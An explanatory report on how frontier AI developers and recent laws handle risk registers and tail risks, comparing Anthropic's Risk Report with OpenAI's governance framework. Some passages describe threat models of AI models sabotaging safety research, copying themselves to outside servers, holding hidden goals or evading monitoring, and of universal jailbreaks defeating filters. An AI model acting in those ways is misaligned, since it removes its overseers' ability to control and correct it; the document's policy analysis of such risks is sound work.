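# Risk registers published by frontier AI developers and whether they capture low-probability risks

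## What risk registers and treatment plans are, and what the law requires AI developers to publish

A risk register is an organisation's list of things that could go wrong in its work. Each entry describes one risk, rates its likelihood and severity, names the person responsible, and records the safeguards in place and the work still to do. Builders, hospitals, banks and government departments routinely keep registers, mostly for their own use.

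Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of them appears to publish a document called a risk register, but they do publish much of what one would contain in other documents. A safety framework describes a developer's ongoing approach to assessing and managing severe risks from its models. A risk report gives the developer's current judgement of how large those risks are. Other documents describe the tests and safeguards for a single model. Laws in the United States and a code of practice in the European Union now influence what these documents contain and who may read them.

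Rare but very large harms are hard to capture in any risk register. A well-organized register can omit the most damaging harm or rate it far too low, and a reader may not be able to tell.

### Ratings and treatment plans

Much of the vocabulary of risk management comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which issues voluntary standards. Its general guide, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The guide describes a cycle in which an organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, compares them with its own criteria, treats those that need it, then monitors the result and starts again. ISO's companion vocabulary defines a risk register as a record of information about identified risks. The definition does not specify any columns, so registers vary a good deal.

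A company's objectives determine what counts as a risk to it. A register based on commercial objectives will mostly list risks such as lawsuits and lost customers, and will include harm to the public only if the company also counts public safety among its objectives. Companies listed on US stock exchanges already have to disclose the risks they face. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should also disclose the risks their products pose to society.

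Treatment is ISO's word for doing something about a risk. The organisation can avoid the risk by dropping the activity, make the harm less likely or less severe, share the risk with someone else, such as an insurer, or knowingly accept it. For an AI developer, avoiding a risk might mean not training or not releasing a model, and making harm less likely might mean adding a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A treatment plan records which of these the organisation has chosen, who will carry it out and by when. If the organisation accepts a risk, as the standard allows, the plan shows that it did so deliberately rather than overlooking the risk.

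Each risk has an inherent rating, which ignores safeguards, and a residual rating, which accounts for them. The difference between the ratings is the developer's claim about how well its safeguards work. If that claim is wrong, the residual rating is also wrong, even if the developer estimated the inherent risk carefully.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, applies this approach to organisations that build or use AI. It requires them to assess AI risks, write a treatment plan, and have management approve both the plan and the residual risk. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard. But each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a certificate is evidence of an orderly process but only weak evidence of how large the risk is.

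### Why tail risks are different

A tail risk is a possible harm that is unlikely but would be very severe. The name comes from the graph of a probability distribution, where rare, extreme outcomes lie in the thin end, called the tail.

Suppose one harm would cost $2 billion and happens once every two years on average, while another would cost $1 trillion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year. Both have an expected cost of $1 billion a year. An organisation learns about the frequent harm from experience, but the rare one has about a 99% chance (0.999^10) of not happening in ten years. With no risk at all, that chance would be 100%, so ten years without the rare harm are almost no evidence about whether the risk exists.

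Frontier AI models do not have ten years of history, and each new model differs from the last, so developers cannot rate a tail risk by counting past disasters. In practice, they have to rely on a threat model, which is a step-by-step description of how a harm could come about, and on measurements of the individual steps.

### The register that SaferAI proposes

In a paper from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, Campos and colleagues propose a register that would be the central record of every risk the developer has identified. It would be an internal tool that staff keep continuously up to date.

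The proposal uses three more terms. Risk tolerance is the most risk the developer will accept, ideally stated as the probability of a given harm per year. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how large a risk is, such as a score on a test of dangerous abilities. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks.

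The table fills in the six fields for an invented developer. The risk is that a criminal group uses the developer's model to break into the control systems of a power grid and causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer's tolerance for this is 0.1% a year.

| Field | What it records | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | The person responsible for managing the risk | Head of product security |
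| Risk level | Inherent and residual level, for the riskiest model | Inherent 2% a year; residual 0.2% a year |
| Key risk indicators | Measurements that stand in for the size of the risk | The model solves 44% of tasks in a test of attacks on industrial control systems |
| Mitigation status and key control indicators | Safeguards, and how well they work | A filter is running and blocks 90% of harmful requests in weekly tests |
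| KRI/KCI mapping | How well safeguards must work at each level of the risk indicator, and the residual risk expected then | Above 40% on the test, the filter must block 95%; expected residual 0.1% a year |
| Action plan | Next steps, with dates, people and resources | Two engineers retrain the filter by 1 March |

The mapping field links the test result to the level of control required. The model has passed 40% on the test, so the 95% requirement applies. The filter falls short of that requirement, and residual risk is twice the tolerance. Under the rule in Campos and colleagues, a developer that cannot reach the required control level must pause development until it can, so retraining the filter by March would not be enough on its own. The paper links tolerance, risk threshold and control threshold, so once the developer sets any two, its model of the risk determines the third.

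To get the numbers, the paper suggests asking panels of experts to estimate the probability of each step in a threat model, using test results to anchor their estimates. In its fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench (a set of hacking tasks) needs a stated level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The paper says in a footnote that links of this kind are hard to establish with current methods.

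The residual figure in the invented entry depends heavily on one assumption, that a filter which blocks 90% of requests removes 90% of the risk. That would be about right if every criminal group tried once and gave up. But if a group tries ten times, each try has an independent 10% chance of getting through, and one success is enough, the chance of at least one success is about 65%. The residual risk is then 1.3% a year, more than six times the figure in the register. Even if the filter blocked the required 95%, at least one of ten tries would succeed about 40% of the time, leaving a risk of 0.8%, eight times the tolerance. Readers couldn't see this from the six fields, because the assumption is in the risk model behind them.

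The register also has no field for how sure the developer is. "0.2% a year" might be the middle of a range from 0.01% to 5%, and for a tail risk the top of the range is what matters. Elsewhere, the paper recommends tests that give an upper bound on what a model can do, which helps with the risk indicator but not with the probabilities. It also recommends that developers disclose their risks, governance and incidents to outsiders, but not that they publish the register.

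### What California requires

None of the legal texts that apply to frontier developers in California, New York, Illinois or the EU requires a document called a risk register. California enacted the first of the three state laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text.

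The law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Those duties concern "catastrophic risk". The law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

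- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out harm from information that is already public in similar form, harm from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

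This definition suits tail risks only in part. It rightly directs developers towards severe harms, but it sets no probability, so it leaves open whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a pandemic is "material". It puts an accident that injures 51 people in the same class as a disaster that kills a million, and it excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents. If the criminals in the hypothetical power grid attack direct the model closely at every step, the attack is hardly conduct without human oversight, so it may not meet the definition even if it causes billions in damage.

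A large frontier developer must publish a framework on its website that describes its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models, its internal governance, and the risks from its internal use of its models. It must review the framework every year. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. This report may be part of a longer document, such as a system card (the technical description that developers release with a model).

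The developer must then comply with its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the developer decides what the framework contains under each heading, so it can lower its risk of violating the framework by committing to less. The law does not require it to state a risk tolerance, give a probability for any harm, or name an owner for each risk.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, rather than the full text, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including unreleased ones. Both these summaries and reports of individual safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the public will get a yearly account of incidents in anonymized, aggregated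 form.

Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Some secrecy is sensible, because a good threat model for a biological attack partly explains how to carry one out. But when a published passage on such a risk is short and reassuring, outsiders often cannot tell whether the analysis behind it is thorough.

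### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started as a different kind of law from California's but ended up similar to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed those amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

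The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the same requirements for a public framework and transparency reports. Developers also send confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments to officials, in New York's case an office within the Department of Financial Services. The bill's wording is slightly firmer in places. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, where the California text has only "approaches", and the office must agree to any schedule for the summaries other than every three months.

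A larger difference is that the New York office can make rules. The act lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. In principle, it could use that power to ask developers for something much closer to a register without a new statute, though the act doesn't oblige it to.

Illinois followed with SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later. Neither California nor New York requires audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the framework and transparency duties. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and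 its fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor sees more than anyone else outside the company, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and sends the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too, so the auditor may know things about a catastrophic risk that the state's emergency agency does not.

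The auditor's report has to cover whether the developer substantially complied with the law, any material deviations, and the state of its internal controls, including whether senior staff have real responsibility. An auditor could therefore notice that a safeguard was described but never implemented, but might not notice that a risk estimate was wrong. If the invented developer had followed its framework exactly and arrived at 0.2% when the true figure was 1.3%, an auditor could find it fully compliant.

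### The EU Code of Practice

In the EU, officials get nearly everything and the public gets a shortened version. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers with the most advanced models. Following the Code is optional. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu says that providers can show compliance by other means and that the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

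Of all these texts, the Code comes closest to describing a register. A company that signs it agrees to compile a list of possible systemic risks, add certain risks that an appendix names outright, and write scenarios for each. It then analyses each risk and decides whether the level is acceptable. If the level is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and goes through the process again. Its framework must contain:

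- criteria for acceptable risk, with defined tiers and a justification;
- the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- an estimate of when it expects a model to pass the highest tier that its models have reached so far;
- the allocation of responsibility for managing systemic risk.

Compared with SaferAI's fields, the Code's requirements cover a list of risks, a level, something like a mapping from level to safeguard, and at least a general allocation of ownership. The Code's opening recitals also invoke the precautionary principle for risks where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment. That describes most tail risks fairly well, but the recitals do not bind developers to a particular number.

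The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets unredacted access to the framework within five business days of the framework's confirmation. It also receives the Code's model report, which covers the risk assessment and safeguards for one model. EU law requires the office to keep what it receives confidential. Signatories agree to publish summarised versions of both documents, but only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive material and anything whose publication would weaken a safeguard.

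| Text | What the public sees | What the developer discloses in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; transparency report for each new model, with summaries of risk assessments | To the state: summaries of internal-use assessments; individual incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same documents; a list of large developers that have filed with the state | To the state: the same two kinds of report |
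| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audits from January 2028) | The same documents; audit summary and redacted audit report | To the state: the same two kinds of report. To the auditor: unredacted documents |
| EU Code of Practice | Summarised framework and model reports, where necessary | To the AI Office: full framework and model reports |

An outside reader can therefore learn a fair amount about how a developer says it manages risk, but much less about the ratings it assigns. If a published framework does not mention some rare harm, the omission alone does not show whether the developer overlooked it or assessed it in a document that only officials see. This is clearest for internal-use assessments, since the American laws keep even their summaries from the public.

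### Four ways to miss a tail risk

A developer can miss a rare and very large harm at four separate points, and doing well at one does not make up for failing at another. The invented grid entry can illustrate all four.

The register may omit a harm. The entry names criminals as the attackers, so it would not cover the developer's own model damaging a power grid during internal testing with no criminals involved. Improving the filter for customers' requests would not prevent this. Omissions are the hardest failure for outsiders to see because there is no text to criticise.

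The developer may have listed the harm but rated it too low. For example, the experts may have put the inherent risk at 2% when the evidence allowed anything up to 20%, or multiplied the probabilities of several steps as if they were independent when the steps tend to succeed or fail together. A low rating also means the entry gets less money and attention, which makes the error less likely to be found.

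The rating can also be sound while the safeguard does not work. For example, the filter might block 90% of requests in the weekly test, but the test uses last year's attack methods, or an engineer has switched the filter off for one large customer. The register would still list a residual risk of 0.2%. To discover this failure, somebody has to test the running safeguard against people trying to get past it.

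Finally, a register can become outdated even if every field was correct when the developer filled it in. For example, new software tools could raise the same model's score on the attack test from 44% to 70%, or a rival could release a similar model with no filter, and criminals could learn from it which methods work. SaferAI's proposal asks for a continuously updated register, whereas the three state laws require a yearly review of the framework, and a developer can release several models in that time.

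## What the published documents contain

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is the published document closest to a risk register. It is more than 100 pages long, but a table near the beginning summarizes how the company sees its catastrophic risks. The table has a column for each of four threat models, with rows for the threat, the AI models concerned, what those models can do and how people use them, the safeguards in place, the plans, and an overall rating.

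Anthropic rates the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means that an AI model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering safety research results. Anthropic gives a "very low" rating to automated research and development, where AI speeds up technology so much that it upsets the balance of power or escapes human control. It rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from newly invented ones, which could do far more damage than COVID-19, as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

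The column on known weapons reads as follows when put into plainer words.

| Row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A person or small group with limited resources uses an AI model to get a chemical or biological weapon |
| Relevant models | Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model under Anthropic's stronger protections, and Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable under its basic ones |
| Usage and capabilities | Both models are on sale and widely used. Opus 4.6 knows a great deal of biology and chemistry, Sonnet 4 noticeably less |
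| Current safeguards | Stronger protections: filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards for outsiders who get past them, fixes for the holes they find, vetting of customers who are exempt from the filters, searches for widely shared ways round them, and controls against theft of the model. Basic protections: training the model to refuse, and channels for reporting problems |
| Looking forward | Keep watching for new ways round the filters, and keep developing the rules for exempt customers |
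| Overall rating | "Very low but not negligible" |

### How the column compares with a register

This column is based on a 17-page chapter of the report. The chapter has good information for some of the six fields in SaferAI's proposed register and none for others.

Anthropic rates the residual risk but gives no matching rating for the inherent risk. It comes closest when it writes that the route it considers most likely would be a very significant threat without its safeguards. In that route, an attacker uses a publicly known "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. The low rating for Opus 4.6 therefore depends heavily on the filters, though a reader can't work out how heavily.

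The published documents contain many risk indicators. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude with its safeguards removed scored 63%, though every participant made critical errors. Anthropic reports this as a 2.53-fold improvement, below the 2.8-fold threshold for its stronger protections.

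However, that result comes from Claude Opus 4, an older model than Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not repeat the trial on Opus 4.6 because it reserves the expensive trials for weaker models, where it needs to know whether the basic protections are enough. For Opus 4.6, it relies on cheaper automated tests. Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 on one set of virology tasks, above the threshold of 0.8.

This is a reasonable way to decide which protections a model gets, since Opus 4.6 gets the stronger ones either way. It's less good for rating the remaining risk, because if the filters fail, the damage depends on how much the newest model helps an attacker, and the report's most direct measurement of that is out of date. Anthropic says it is significantly uncertain about the risk from Opus 4 and later models, partly because experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory skill matters.

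The chapter also has something like a control indicator. In 2025, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The February report says the company knows of no such day in at least the previous six months. It also says that jailbreaks found privately, by paid testers and outside experts, took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped, but the public text doesn't give the repair times.

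The prediction is more reassuring if an attacker needs help over a long period than if one session is enough. If jailbreaks worked on one day in ten, someone who needed help throughout a 60-day project would get it on about six days, but someone who needed a single long session could wait for a day when jailbreaks worked. Anthropic assumes that attackers without expertise need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and says it would be less confident if short sessions were enough. A register with only the six SaferAI fields would have left out this assumption, so the longer format is better here.

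Other fields are missing:

- **Owner.** The chapter names nobody who is responsible for this risk. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The officer is responsible for carrying out the policy as a whole.
- **Probability.** The chapter gives no numerical chance of an attack, with or without Anthropic's models. An appendix mentions that the company sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage when it chooses its threat models, but the chapter doesn't include any.
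- **Deadline.** Anthropic says it is working on faster repairs and will return to the subject in its next report. That is as close as the chapter comes to a date, and it gives no staff or budget. The company keeps its goals for new safeguards in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap.
- **Mapping.** More capable models get stronger protections, but the chapter doesn't give the residual risk to expect at each level of capability.

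Without a probability, a reader can't compare the rating with a risk tolerance. "Very low but not negligible" could mean a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance per year, which are very different risks for a weapon that could start a pandemic.

### A more detailed list inside the sabotage chapter

The sabotage column has only one rating, but the supporting chapter divides the threat into eight "pathways". Each pathway has its own entry, with labels for how often a model would have to misbehave and how complex its actions would have to be. The entry also lists the factors that reduce the risk and rates each one weak, moderate or strong.

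For example, one pathway is "self-exfiltration", where the model copies itself to an outside server and keeps running there. Anthropic labels the frequency low and the complexity high, because the theft would take a small number of suspicious actions and a good deal of planning. It counts three moderate factors:

- monitoring of the model's internal use;
- the lack of evidence that the model has hidden goals that would lead it to try;
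- the limited harm it could do from outside.

Security measures specific to the model's files count as weak, as does the model's limited ability to pay its own way afterwards.

This entry is much more useful than the summary table to anyone who wants to dispute the rating, because it shows which safeguard supports which judgement. But the entry has no rating of its own, and Anthropic gives no formula for combining weak and moderate factors into "very low". Several of the factors also rest on the same evidence, so a reader who counted them as separate layers of protection would be too optimistic. For example, if the tests for hidden goals were wrong, they would be wrong for most of the pathways at once.

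Another table in the chapter lists the claims that the argument depends on, each with an event that would cast doubt on it. Anthropic would doubt the claim that monitoring lets people see what the model does if a new model were deployed in a relevant setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could meaningfully see its behaviour. A score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, would cast doubt on the claim that the model has no new abilities that would defeat the safeguards. SaferAI's register has no field for such events. Including them is sensible because staff and outsiders then know in advance what would make an entry out of date.

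### From a pilot to a report on the whole company

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first attempt at this format. Anthropic published it in October 2025 as practice for duties it expected to have later. It covered only sabotage, and mostly one model, Claude Opus 4, as of summer 2025. It found the risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

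Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" carefully. Anthropic's policy at the time called for an "affirmative case" that risks were at acceptable levels, and that wording might suggest that the company had met a target set beforehand. In the pilot, they only described how large they thought the risk was. The February report also gives ratings without stating a tolerance to compare them with.

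Two teams reviewed the pilot: an internal group whose job is to find faults in Anthropic's safety arguments, and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both saw unpublished evidence. They agreed with the assessed level of risk but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence behind it.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the method to a newer model, and the February report extended it to the other threats. The sabotage rating for Opus 4.6 has almost the same wording as the pilot's rating for Opus 4. Both ratings may be correct, but the wording is too coarse to show whether the risk doubled or halved between the two models. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) that Anthropic's August report raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

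A system card mainly describes what one new model can do. The February risk report also covers safeguards and Anthropic's activities as a whole, including models that only staff use. For example, it includes a short assessment of a version of Claude trained to refuse less often, which Anthropic uses to test dangerous abilities and does not sell.

Coverage of internal models matters for tail risks because a model can do harm or be stolen before the public hears of it. The July 2026 edition of the Responsible Scaling Policy requires somewhat less coverage of internal models than the February report provided. A report must cover every publicly released model, but it must cover an internal one only if Anthropic has decided that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Anthropic would not have to include an unreleased model just because it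 was unusually good at designing weapons, though it may do so voluntarily.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's main legal document, the May 2026 edition of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out the rules the company follows when assessing risk, whereas Anthropic's report gives the results of an assessment. OpenAI's document serves as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the EU Code of Practice.

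The framework lists four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control over a model. Its definition of severe harm uses nearly the same figures as California's law.

For three of the four risks, OpenAI describes three tiers of model ability. On CBRN weapons, for instance, a model reaches Tier 2 when it can give people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. Harmful manipulation has no tiers yet. OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are provisional.

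Tier 2 concerns roughly the same harm as Anthropic's column on known weapons, so the two entries are easy to compare. Anthropic's entry contains test scores, a list of safeguards and a rating. OpenAI's entry defines the danger level, but the framework doesn't place any current model in a tier. The results for each model go into a model report, and OpenAI publishes details in system cards or other documents at launch. A reader who wants a full entry has to combine the framework with the latest system card, and perhaps with several if more than one model is in use.

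OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the three risks with tiers, but its framework doesn't include those estimates or specify whether they are numbers or words.

OpenAI's framework includes a firm rule that the company will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards bring the risk down. This is a stronger commitment than anything in Anthropic's summary table, but its strength depends on what "acceptable" means. The framework gives no figure, and refers instead to the tiers, safety margins and a judgement on all the evidence. OpenAI also promises to record why it finds each model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would change that judgement. The framework does not list these conditions, whereas Anthropic has published a table of them for sabotage.

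OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, is responsible for complying with the Code. Several officials, including the Head of Preparedness and the Chief Information Security Officer, may propose changes to the framework, but none of them is listed as the owner of a particular risk.

The process in OpenAI's framework covers models that the company has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades human oversight. An accident with an unreleased model that did not involve evading oversight might therefore fall outside the process.

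OpenAI also has an older, voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework, for the risks it considers most serious. The two documents overlap, but the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the computing thresholds in the laws. The April 2025 edition tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with levels called High and Critical. "Tier 3" in one document and "Critical" in the other may not mean the same thing. Keeping two lists could help with rare harms if each covered what the other missed, but some harms might not clearly belong on either.

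### Other developers

Most other large developers publish documents closer to OpenAI's framework than to Anthropic's report. The 2025 editions of these documents mostly listed a few kinds of harm and the level of model ability at which stronger safeguards would apply, though later revisions may have changed this.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set "critical capability levels" for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and had a more tentative section on models that might undermine human control. Amazon's framework of February 2025 set one critical threshold each for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

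Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk. Meta started from the disasters it wanted to prevent and worked back to the abilities a model would need to cause them, so its list resembles the first column of a risk register more than the others do. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published the same month, covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy on a scale from low to critical.

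xAI was unusual in publishing numbers. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set a limit for release: the model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted queries in a test. This is a control indicator with a target, which is what SaferAI asks for, though it measures refusals and leaves open how likely a catastrophe is.

In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed developer of AI models, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework used "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks the two organizations considered intolerable.

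### The two main formats side by side

The table compares Anthropic's February report, together with the policy behind it, with OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | Sabotage by AI models; automated research; known chemical and biological weapons; new ones | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Form of rating | Words, such as "very low" | Three tiers of model ability; none yet for manipulation |
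| Current rating included | Yes, for each risk | No; results for each model appear elsewhere |
| Owner of each risk | None named; two senior officials approve the report | None named; two legal entities are responsible for compliance |
| Treatment | Safeguards and plans for each risk | General safeguards, and a rule against deploying a model above acceptable risk |
| Review | New report every three to six months | Framework at least yearly; decision on updating model reports every six months |
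| Residual risk | Stated in words | Assessed, but not stated in the framework |

Neither company gives a probability of catastrophe or names an owner for each risk. Leaving out the owners is probably easier to excuse, because both companies may well assign them internally, and publishing the names of people who guard against bioterrorism could put those people in danger. Publishing job titles would be safer and would still let outsiders see whether anyone is responsible for each risk.

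The lack of a probability estimate is a greater problem for tail risks. A capability tier describes what a model can do, which is only one step in a threat model. The chance of disaster also depends on how many people would try to cause one and how well the safeguards hold, so two developers could place their models in the same tier even if one model posed ten times the risk of the other. A rating in words covers the whole threat model, but another company's "very low" need not mean the same as Anthropic's.

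### What the companies remove

Anthropic marks its redactions, and in the February report it gives two reasons for them, public safety and the protection of intellectual property. The chapter on known weapons lists eight ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model, and the seventh reads only "redacted". Citing public safety, Anthropic also removed an appendix to the report and a whole section on safeguards from this chapter. It cites intellectual property for cuts elsewhere, including in its description of how it filters training data and in a passage on how readily the version of Claude made for government goes along with tasks that would normally count as misuse.

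Redacting the seventh route makes the tail risk harder to assess. Publishing the route might help an attacker, so the redaction could easily be right. But the rating of "very low but not negligible" still includes that route, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is a minor variant or the most dangerous item on the list.

Anthropic's grounds for redacting its reports have stayed much the same since the pilot. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) removed text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit to justify publishing. It repeated both grounds in an April 2026 report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The current Responsible Scaling Policy adds legal obligations and personal privacy, and it doesn't treat the list as complete. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason, though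 it warns that the reason will often be very general.

As a partial remedy, the policy lets more people read the full text. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Outside reviewers receive a version with only legally necessary cuts and publish their opinion of the reasoning and the redactions. If the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic briefs on its risk reports, asks for an outside review, the company must also arrange one, though it may be private. Without such a request, Anthropic must arrange one only if the report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research, and the company's leadership and the trust decide that the cuts are so extensive that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. So unless the trust asked, a heavily redacted chapter on biological weapons would not need an outside review if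 the models were still below the research threshold, as Anthropic judged its models to be in February.

OpenAI's framework has no marked redactions. Because it summarizes a longer document, it can omit material without showing where, as the EU Code allows. The lack of marked omissions makes it easier to read than Anthropic's report but harder to question, because readers don't know what places to ask about.

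Anthropic gave METR non-public material to review the February report's chapter on automated research, which carries the lowest risk rating of the four. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the chapter does not adequately support its finding of very low risk. The risk may still be very low, even if the chapter's argument is weak. But the summary table presents this rating in the same form as the others, without indicating that the case for it is contested.

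## How developers choose which risks to list

Anthropic's February report covers four threats, and OpenAI's framework covers four that only partly overlap with them. Both developers chose from a much wider range of possible harms. A harm they leave out gets no rating or threat model, and usually no dedicated tests, so whether a rare disaster appears in the documents depends largely on this choice.

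### Where the candidates come from

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the usual process. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In threat modelling, analysts can start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how an AI model might help cause it. Or they can start with a model's abilities and ask what harm could follow from misuse or accident. They then work out a detailed scenario that specifies the tasks an attacker would need to complete and the model abilities the attacker would exploit. To do this, they use forecasts, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies.

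A developer that starts from disasters will find only those that somebody has already imagined. Starting from the model's abilities can reveal new harms, but only from abilities the developer knows the model has. The Forum says that good threat modelling usually combines both approaches.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists similar inputs: tests for deception and unexpected abilities, advice from outside experts, evaluations by METR and by British and American government institutes, and research on risks that may emerge later, such as automated AI research. Searching for unknown risks is less standard across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum says "some developers" do it, for instance by studying how people use a model after release.

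The process also tends to leave little written record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. So a company might consult excellent experts and still have no written list of the risks it considered.

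### What the filters require

An appendix to the February report sets out how Anthropic decides which threats get priority. It looks for:

- high potential damage combined with a high likelihood of that damage;
- a clear role for AI in creating risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions create;
- scenarios that survive a comparison with history, with lower priority for attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern;
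- some additional factors, such as whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether early warning signs would be hard to get.

Anthropic lists sabotage because of its effect on other risks. It prioritises forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%. Because that increase is half of the original risk, Anthropic counts the expected harm from sabotage as about half that of the catastrophe itself.

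OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the "foreseeable and material" test from California's law, which sets no probability.

The Frontier Model Forum gives four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework. The model must add risk compared with existing tools, the harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible pathway to it, and the harm could be instantaneous or irreversible. The Forum writes that "a risk can be credible even if it's unlikely to occur", but it also warns developers against becoming too speculative.

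The EU Code names four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. To find others, a signatory uses information about its own model, similar models and past incidents. It considers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decides which risks are systemic. None of the other three filters requires a developer to search for risks.

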